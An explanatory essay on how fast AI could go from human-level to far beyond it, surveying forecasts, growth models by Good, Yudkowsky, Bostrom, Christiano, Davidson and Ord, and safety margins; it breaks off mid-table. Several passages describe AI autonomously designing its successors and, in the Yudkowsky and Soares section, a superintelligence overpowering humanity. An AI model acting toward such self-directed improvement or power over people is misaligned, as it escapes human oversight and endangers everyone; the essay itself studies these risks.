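# Fast AI takeoff and the case for safety margins when its timing is uncertain

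## What takeoff speed means and why it is uncertain

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Estimates range from days to decades. The length matters because testing a system, securing it against theft and writing laws about it all take time, and a shorter takeoff would leave people less time for this work once it has begun.

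The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to out-think any person could also design better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed nearly thirty publications from Good onward and found that most of the terms writers coined for the idea were never used again. Much of the disagreement about takeoff comes from people answering different questions.

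### Start, speed, continuity and effects

The date takeoff begins is separate from its speed. Someone can expect it to start in 2027 and last ten years, or to start in 2050 and finish in a month. Forecasters usually use "timelines" to refer to the date, and a short timeline does not by itself imply a fast takeoff.

Takeoff speed is hard to define because it depends on when we say takeoff starts and ends. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) considered a related period, the transition from AI progress driven by humans to AI progress driven by AI. They suggested that the transition starts when one per cent more AI labour speeds up progress a tenth as much as one per cent more human labour, and ends when that ratio passes nine tenths. They called these cut-offs arbitrary. Whichever cut-offs are chosen, they wrote, the transition could take anything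 from months to decades, and progress afterwards could be twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

AI progress could be continuous and still be very fast. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend, but the trend itself can be steep. For example, a quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without departing from its trend.

Under the best-known definition, even a "slow" takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth on record by a wide margin. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy took roughly fifteen years to double when the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the subject in 2008. In more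 recent lectures, which appear in Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano expects much faster capability gains within a year or two, which is compatible with a slow takeoff in his sense.

His 2018 definition also measures output, which may not reflect what AI is capable of. A firm may take years to reorganise its work around a system that could already do most of it, and a laboratory may keep its strongest system for its own research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines AI research as "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, even if regulation or slow adoption keeps the humans in their jobs. It also allows for the possibility that AI becomes very good at finding better algorithms but not much better at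 the wider range of economically useful tasks. In that case, economic statistics could stay nearly flat for a while during a takeoff that was fast by laboratory measures, and anyone watching only those statistics would notice it late.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. People agree on this basic idea but define the term differently. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note about it, they reported that writers use the term for anything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply it to any case in which a model's abilities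 help to improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense has been going on for some time, since AI already writes code that goes into new AI. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet happened in their sense of the term. Readers learn almost nothing from a headline announcing that it has begun unless they know which sense the writer meant. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, which is autonomous, from a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity compounds.

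For technical purposes, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the term with "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to build a model). This definition distinguishes automating research from accelerating it. Fully automated research can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some necessary input runs short. Good, by contrast, thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines.

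"Intelligence explosion" ordinarily means an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI's own research work, that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the phrase for a mathematical limiting case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Most people would think it impossible for any physical process to do this, but a person who thinks so can still consider the acceleration quite likely.

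People might also fail to recognise the start of a takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI research, comparing the strength of the self-improvement feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the model, this threshold need not correspond to any particular level of ability. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is still below 1. This result comes from a model, not from measurements of any laboratory, but it gives reason to doubt that a capability chart alone would show when takeoff starts.

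### The three feedback loops

AI can contribute to its own improvement by more than one route. Davidson and colleagues separate three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after the main training run.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that factories turn out better chips.
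- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips, including the mining and transport that this requires.

Each loop has a generation time, which is how long it takes to complete once. For software, the main delay is training a new leading model, which Davidson and colleagues estimate takes about three months. Refinements after training take much less time. For chip technology, new designs can go into production within weeks, but a small number of better chips makes little difference. They used the growth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue to estimate that making enough new chips to match the existing stock would take about twelve months, or somewhat less if developers gave a larger share of the new chips to their biggest training runs. New chip factories take years to build. The software loop could therefore repeat four times in a year, before the production loop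 had finished once.

They also expect AI to take over software research before chip design or chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it and have direct access to their own working methods. Much of the skill in chip design, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and testing a new idea requires physical experiments. Chip production also requires robotics, an area in which AI has advanced relatively slowly.

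This is why the fastest takeoff scenarios are nearly all about software. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms and data alone, with the stock of computer chips held fixed. If the software loop is too weak for that, the chip loops could still produce an explosion later, but probably a less sudden one. A sudden explosion requires a large improvement from each trip round the loop as well as a short generation time, and there is much less evidence about the size of the improvement. The delays might also shrink as AI finds quicker ways to train models and build chips.

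### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, publishes some of the most explicit predictions. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone called the "automated coder". In the three months since the group's previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

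In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecast dates only slightly closer. It also clarified a point that their earlier work had left ambiguous, which is that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. Halstead gave a 60% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after making the model's output less confident because he thought it was overconfident. He therefore leaves a 20% chance that it will take more than eight years, even though outsiders tend to regard his group as alarmist.

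The same AI Futures Project post is one of the few sources that show a forecaster's uncertainty about takeoff speed as well as dates. Halstead simulated the time between an automated coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For each simulation, he picked the maximum time at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for delays that an idealised model would miss.

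METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They put the probability of AI that can automate all white-collar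 work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this revision. The group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's work, so some revision was warranted. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the most extreme near-term warnings remain outliers even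 in the small circle of people who work on these risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

Researchers outside that circle have tended to give later dates. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reported in March 2025 that predictions for the arrival of superintelligent AI, which would far surpass human cognitive abilities, ranged from two or three years to a couple of decades. The short figure was common among people inside the AI laboratories, and the long one was the median guess of machine-learning researchers at large. These predictions are only loosely comparable with the AI Futures Project's, because superintelligence is a higher bar than the automation of white-collar work, the researchers made their guesses well before METR's report, and the AI Futures Project assumes that nothing holds development back.

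Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. However, eighteen months is a short period, and forecasters who were right about benchmarks in 2026 may still be wrong about takeoff.

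These dates all concern when some threshold arrives, but an older survey covered speed. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that polls machine-learning researchers, asked about a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. The question was about technological progress in general, and five years is slow compared with the scenarios above. Still, the result is striking for a broad sample of the field, and it predates nearly all the current evidence.

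### Preparing for an unknown pace

In engineering, a safety margin is the strength a structure has beyond the load its designers expect it to carry. If the heaviest expected lorry weighs 20 tonnes and a bridge can bear 60, the bridge has a safety factor of three. The extra strength allows for what the designers do not know, such as a flaw in the steel or a lorry heavier than they expected.

A safety margin for AI takeoff consists of safeguards, knowledge and response time beyond what the expected pace of progress would require. Response time is the time from the first sign of a dangerous capability to a working safeguard. If a safeguard takes twelve months to build and, at the expected pace, serious danger arrives eighteen months after the first sign, there are six months to spare. If progress is twice as fast as expected, the danger arrives after nine months and the safeguard is three months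 late.

Bridge engineers can load a beam until it breaks and look up what lorries weigh, but nobody has comparable data on AI takeoffs. It is hard to know when preparation must be complete if the start date is unknown, or how much is enough if the speed is unknown. Preparation also takes resources, and safeguards built too early may fit systems that nobody ends up using, so the practical question is how much to prepare under this uncertainty. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer.

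The answer depends partly on which of three views of takeoff is closest to the truth. In the first, a system that becomes able to improve itself jumps from about human level to far beyond it, perhaps within days and with little warning. In the second, there is no jump, but each software improvement speeds up the next so much that years of progress happen in months. In the third, scarce computing power, slow experiments and the messiness of real work keep progress gradual. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in support of this third view.

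## The view that takeoff would be sudden

Most versions of the sudden-takeoff view are based on Good's 1965 argument. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed that argument in 2013 and 2014, before today's language models existed, and some of their reasoning has held up better than the rest.

### Good's argument

Good made the argument in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Written out in steps, it runs:

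1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Suppose that people build one.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, so it could design something better than itself.
5. (Implied) The new machine could design a better one still, and so on.
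6. (Unstated) Each improvement makes the next at least as easy.
7. There would therefore be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on the feedback loop, notes that Good only implied the repetition in step 5. He left out step 6, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

Suppose each machine is 10% better at design than the one before. If each improvement is 5% harder to find than the last, each round takes about 95% as long as the previous one, and after ten rounds a round takes less than two thirds of the original time. If each improvement is 20% harder to find, each round takes 9% longer, and after ten rounds a round takes more than twice the original time. Progress then slows even though machines do all the work and are still getting better. "At least as easy" therefore means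 at least as easy for the machine doing the work, so the problems themselves can get harder as long as the designers improve faster.

Good's argument also leaves open how long this would take. It would still hold if each machine needed ten years to design the next, but the takeoff would not be sudden.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the missing premise as a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or obtain more computing power, which makes it more intelligent, and it can use the extra intelligence in the same way. He called the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. The report followed his late 2008 online debate with Hanson over whether AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly.

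He described three possible outcomes using k, the nuclear physicists' symbol for the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. For example, an AI's improvement might grow only as the logarithm of the work it does. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work would yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 would raise the total to only about 6.000003. If k is slightly above 1, growth is roughly exponential, like that of the world economy, and AI speeds it up gradually. If k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly, there is an explosion.

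Quick reinvestment matters because gains compound. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the AI could keep reinvesting the hourly return, the original stake would grow about 6,300 times in a year. He therefore expected an AI to start by improving its own code and using computers it could rent at short notice, and to build new chip factories later.

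His scenario also requires the AI to turn intelligence into power over the physical world. He suggested that it might learn to predict protein structures and then use custom proteins to build molecular machinery. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made protein structure prediction largely routine without any such cascade, so that milestone was a poor guide to how close an explosion was. A more general system might still be able to do what he described.

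Yudkowsky based much of his case for high returns on human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and works through random mutation and recombination, yet it improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or slightly increasing rate. There is no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. He argued that a process that got better at improving with every gain, unlike natural selection, would make the same progress faster and faster.

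The fossil record is reasonable evidence against very sharply diminishing returns in evolution, but it gives no estimate of k for software. He acknowledged that it is hard to measure how much cleverer one ancestor was than another. He also thought that selection for intelligence had probably intensified over time, in which case part of the steady progress came from stronger selection. He was almost certain that evolution, human engineers and AI engineers face different difficulty curves.

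Yudkowsky also argued that past human progress understates what an AI could do. People have used the gains from agriculture, science and computers to make many things, but they have never been able to make their own brains larger or faster. There is also no known reason why intelligence should become much harder to improve just above the human level. Psychologists have found many flaws in human reasoning, which he took as evidence that a better design is possible.

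He thought humanity as a whole would be easier to outcompete than its size suggests. By a crude count, seven billion brains perform something like 10²⁶ operations a second, but most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend years in school and pass on what they know slowly through speech. After allowing for these losses, he suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete. AI companies have since bought far more than such a project could have afforded in 2013, and no single system has outpaced the rest of the world's research. This counts against his estimate, although better algorithms could still change the comparison.

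What he called a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy is the part of his argument most relevant to suddenness. An AI that is poor at improving itself soon gets stuck without outside help, as all the AIs of 2013 did, while one that is good enough keeps improving and speeds up. Some systems would fall in between and make slow, steady progress, but he expected this range to be narrow and any system in it to be moving towards the fast end. If he was right, people could watch self-improvement fail for years and have little warning before it worked.

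Yudkowsky was much less certain about how long the process would take. He wrote that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds. He also conceded that his model gave only vague qualitative predictions, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, summarised the same question in a formula:

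Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain. Bostrom called the formula "merely qualitative" because nobody has specified how to measure any of the three quantities. The formula helps distinguish two ways takeoff could be fast, through more design effort or through the system becoming easier to improve.

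He expected the effort to improve an AI system to grow in two phases. When the system reaches human level, it attracts money and researchers, and people still do most of the work on it. Later it may reach what he called the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than the project's staff and the rest of the world combined. From then on, any gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort.

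Suppose that the system does all the work and that its effort equals its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is a constant, k (different from Yudkowsky's k), the formula becomes dI/dt = I/k. The solution is exponential growth, I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Each doubling takes the same time, about 0.69k.

Suppose instead that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it equals 1/I. Dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I². If the starting level is A, the solution is I = A/(1 − At), which reaches infinity when t = 1/A. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

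The table gives the time for each doubling when intelligence starts at 1 and k is 1. It also includes a case Bostrom did not work through, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

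The system does all its own research in every row. The rows differ only in how recalcitrance changes, which is Good's missing premise again.

Bostrom also gave a numerical example, in which constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to that capability. From the crossover, where the system's own effort equals the outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months. By his equation, the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. The system is a thousand times more capable just under 18 months after the crossover, and its capability becomes infinite in the equation at 18 months.

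*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says such curves may fit well over a large range of capability and then fail once some limit constrains growth. It also shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, a condition that Bostrom's equation leaves out.

Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists them as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Bostrom's next chapter extends "fast" to weeks. A fast takeoff would leave hardly any time for news to spread or for anyone to react, so people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared. A moderate takeoff would give them some time to respond, but governments and companies would be competing for advantage during great upheaval. A slow takeoff could leave time for several projects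 to develop side by side.

He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. People often attribute a stronger claim to him. Even his example of growth to infinity, with its thousandfold gain in 18 months, is a moderate takeoff by his definition.

The reading guide's author was not persuaded, and thought the most controversial step was the assumption that rapid progress before the crossover would either itself be explosive or soon bring the crossover about. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching the web, and Google makes searching 10% faster, the company saves 0.05% of its working time and makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to replace a large share of its maker's work before this feedback speeds up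 progress much.

### Reasons to expect a jump

None of these equations produces a discontinuity. That would require an abrupt drop in recalcitrance, and Bostrom described several ways this could happen when AI is around human level.

One way takeoff could be sudden is if researchers have everything needed for human-level AI except a single insight. Once they find it, the finished system might go straight from below human level to far above it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* grants that this is conceivable but objects that it rarely seems to happen on a large scale in any field, and that nothing about it is specific to intelligence.

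Hardware or data might also already be available when software that can use it arrives, which Bostrom called an overhang. If a program reached human level on a personal computer, a million dollars could buy it thousands of times more computing power. A system that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could read the Library of Congress within weeks. It would then know far more than any person, without any improvement to its algorithms.

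In another comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reader asks why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This objection has held up well. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of text long before the models match people at most tasks, and they already use very large data centres. Bostrom had allowed for such heavy hardware use, noting that a first human-level system running on expensive supercomputers would be hard to scale up cheaply. Part of the hardware argument still holds, because the computers that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

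His most interesting suggestion is a threshold of generality. A system might have two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that reasons generally, and use whichever gives the better answer. If the specialised part stays at 50 on some scale while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month, the system's score does not move for four months, and observers conclude that it is hard to improve. In the fifth month the general part overtakes the specialised one, and the score begins to rise by 10 points a month.

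This would surprise anyone who watched only the overall score. But the general part was improving at the same rate throughout, so researchers who tested it separately could have predicted the change. The overall score changes slope suddenly without jumping. There would still be less useful warning if nobody was measuring the general part.

Yudkowsky described another threshold, which combines hardware with self-improvement. Extra computing power makes each algorithmic improvement worth more, so it could raise k from below 1 to above it. He worried that a group excited by promising early results might run an existing design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power and set off an intelligence explosion without any sign of it in smaller tests. He saw no good way to estimate how likely this was.

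### How often technologies have jumped

The historical record gives some idea of how common large jumps are. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have advanced abruptly. The group collected data on measures such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record was. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

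They examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump that was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and 15 had at least one that was more than a hundred years ahead. Some of the older data were poor, so the researchers also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. Twelve trends (32%) had a jump of at least a hundred years that passed this test, and ten events produced all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive.

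Because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain a large jump, the 32% is a loose upper bound on how often similar trends contain one. It also counts a jump at any point in the period studied, which ranged from fairly short to very long. Only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, which is closer to the chance that any particular advance will be one. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a rougher check, classed 12 of 50 technologies as having a "big" discontinuity.

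Two of the trends involved AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. One was the performance of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition, where the researchers examined AlexNet, the 2012 system that helped to start the current era of AI, but had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

However, a jump of a given number of years is harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. If a capability doubles every year, a ten-year jump means a thousandfold improvement at once. A system that arrived three years ahead of trend would not count as a discontinuity in this study, but it could remove most of the time people had expected to have for preparing safeguards.

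People who expect a sudden takeoff can answer that past technologies are the wrong comparison. Yudkowsky made a general version of this argument in 2013, before the study appeared. He argued that historical base rates work well when a new case resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other. Christmas shopping is similar from year to year, but an AI that redesigns itself is not much like a telegraph cable or a bomb. He also observed that people who rely on base rates choose different comparisons and get different answers. Some compare AI with the agricultural revolution, some with the steady improvement of computer chips, and some with failed prophecies of a new world.

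The reply is reasonable for recursive self-improvement, because none of the technologies in the study took over the work of designing its own successor. It is much less convincing for a late insight or unused hardware, which could cause a jump in any technology. The historical record is relevant to those two causes, and it suggests that large jumps are possible but uncommon. Bostrom acknowledged that the base rate for a transition as fast and large as the one he had in mind is zero, so the case for one depends on whether self-improvement works as he and Yudkowsky described.

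### Whether the danger depends on a sudden takeoff

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that developers don't understand how the AI systems they train work, and so cannot reliably choose their goals. They also argue that humanity would lose a conflict with a far more capable system.

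Neither of these claims is about takeoff speed. If developers never learned to control what a superintelligence wants, it would be as dangerous after ten years of gradual progress as after a weekend. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to study weaker systems, and governments more time to stop the work. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that methods that work on weaker systems would still work on one that could overpower people, and they think humanity would not survive to learn from a failure. Evidence against a sudden takeoff would therefore suggest that the outcome they predict is easier to avoid, but it would not refute their conclusion.

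## The view that takeoff would be continuous but very fast

Some researchers doubt that AI would jump past human ability but expect it to go far beyond that level within a few years, or even months. They think weaker systems would come first and already be changing the world, partly by speeding up AI research. The estimates of speed come from models that economists developed to study innovation.

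### A weaker version comes first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI before anybody builds the AI itself, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. The worse version would still be very useful. He suggested that if the strongest system could make the world economy grow by 100% a year, a weaker one might manage 50%, and would probably be built years earlier, rather than months or decades.

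The argument fails if a slightly worse AI is nearly useless, like a bridge that reaches nine tenths of the way across a river. Christiano thought this was the main point of disagreement. He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world before the most powerful ones arrived, whereas people who expect a sudden takeoff think something makes weak systems far less useful. He reasoned that developers try to get as much use as they can out of what they have. They trade off speed against generality, and the best available combination tends to improve gradually. In the discussion that followed the essay, he said his view would probably change a lot if new algorithms often made problems suddenly a hundred times easier, but he knew of no such case with much economic importance.

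So far, weaker systems have come first, and AI companies use them for much of their programming. This fits Christiano's argument, though it cannot rule out a jump between today's systems and ones that can do the whole job.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The test extends to longer periods, so an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson (2023) called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and reported that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2 throughout.

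World output has rarely accelerated sharply enough to produce a ratio of 4. Davidson calculated that the ratios for the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 were between 2 and 3, and that every ratio since has been below 2. A ratio above 4 may have occurred around the start of agriculture. For the arrival of advanced AI, he expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then some slightly below 2, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

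A takeoff that is slow in this sense could be moderate by Bostrom's definition. Christiano wrote that policymakers would have time to understand what was happening, but only a few years, and could easily fail unless they had prepared.

Even a takeoff that passes his test could feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows this case with human output growing by 3% a year and both outputs reaching 100 in year 0.

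| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 90 | |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 95 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 105 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 130 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and then doubles again in one year, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But most of the growth in those four years happens in the last one. Two years before the economy begins to double annually, growth is 11%, which would be extraordinary but might look like a boom.

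Davidson separated the takeoff of AI capabilities from the takeoff of their impact because economic output can lag behind what AI is able to do. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if the amount of machinery and the level of technology stayed fixed, because thinking cannot replace the physical inputs needed to build things such as houses. He thought economic impact was probably more important than capability, but harder to forecast.

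### How continuous progress could take less than a year

Davidson's main forecast was about capabilities. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority.

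How long a continuous takeoff would take depends on how much better AI has to get and how fast it improves. Davidson measured both in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing the gap would take almost six years at the lower rate and two at the higher rate. If the gap were only tenfold and effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, crossing it would take six months, without a jump.

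The gap could be smaller than his best guess because the tasks in a job depend on each other, so AI that can do a fifth of them is hard to use until someone reorganises the work. If progress is fast, better AI arrives before anyone has finished reorganising, and partial automation comes only slightly before full automation. The gap could also be larger, because computers have always been much better at some tasks than others. AI might use its memory, speed and huge supply of training examples to do a fifth of all cognitive work while remaining far from doing the rest.

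He expected fast growth because companies could spend far more on chips and research once AI was obviously valuable, and because AI would help with the research. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would already make AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect would increase as AI took over more tasks, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

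Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff would last less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. Even if progress was continuous, he put the chance of takeoff lasting less than a year at about 15%. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of his work, compares fast but continuous progress to Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down even though no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away. It also reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of the end of takeoff.

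He described these probabilities as unstable, and they depend heavily on how much computing power it takes to train such an AI. His median was 10³⁶ operations using the algorithms of 2020. When he assumed 10³¹ instead, he raised the chance of a takeoff of less than a year from 25% to 40%. A lower requirement makes takeoff both sooner and faster, partly because a company can increase its spending on a training run very quickly when it isn't yet using a large share of the world's chips. Someone who expects such an AI soon therefore has some reason to expect a fast takeoff.

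### The growth model for software

Good's argument holds only if each improvement is at least as easy to find as the one before. The economist Charles Jones developed a mathematical model of how hard new ideas are to find, and several researchers have since applied it to AI. The version here follows *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University. In this model, A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much cognitive work the software does with a given amount of computing power.

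1. Research improves software at the rate dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress. β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as software improves.
2. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as software gets better. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29%.
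3. When AI does all the research, L = CA, where C is the computing power set aside for it. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.
4. Substituting CA for L gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
5. In a software intelligence explosion C is fixed, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1.

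The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, which is why the dividing line is r = 1.

Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but otherwise generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. Anyone comparing estimates of r from different papers has to check which quantity the writer means.

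In the model, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a doubling that takes 3 months and continues until software is about a thousand times as efficient.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
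| Tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 3 months | 7.6 months |
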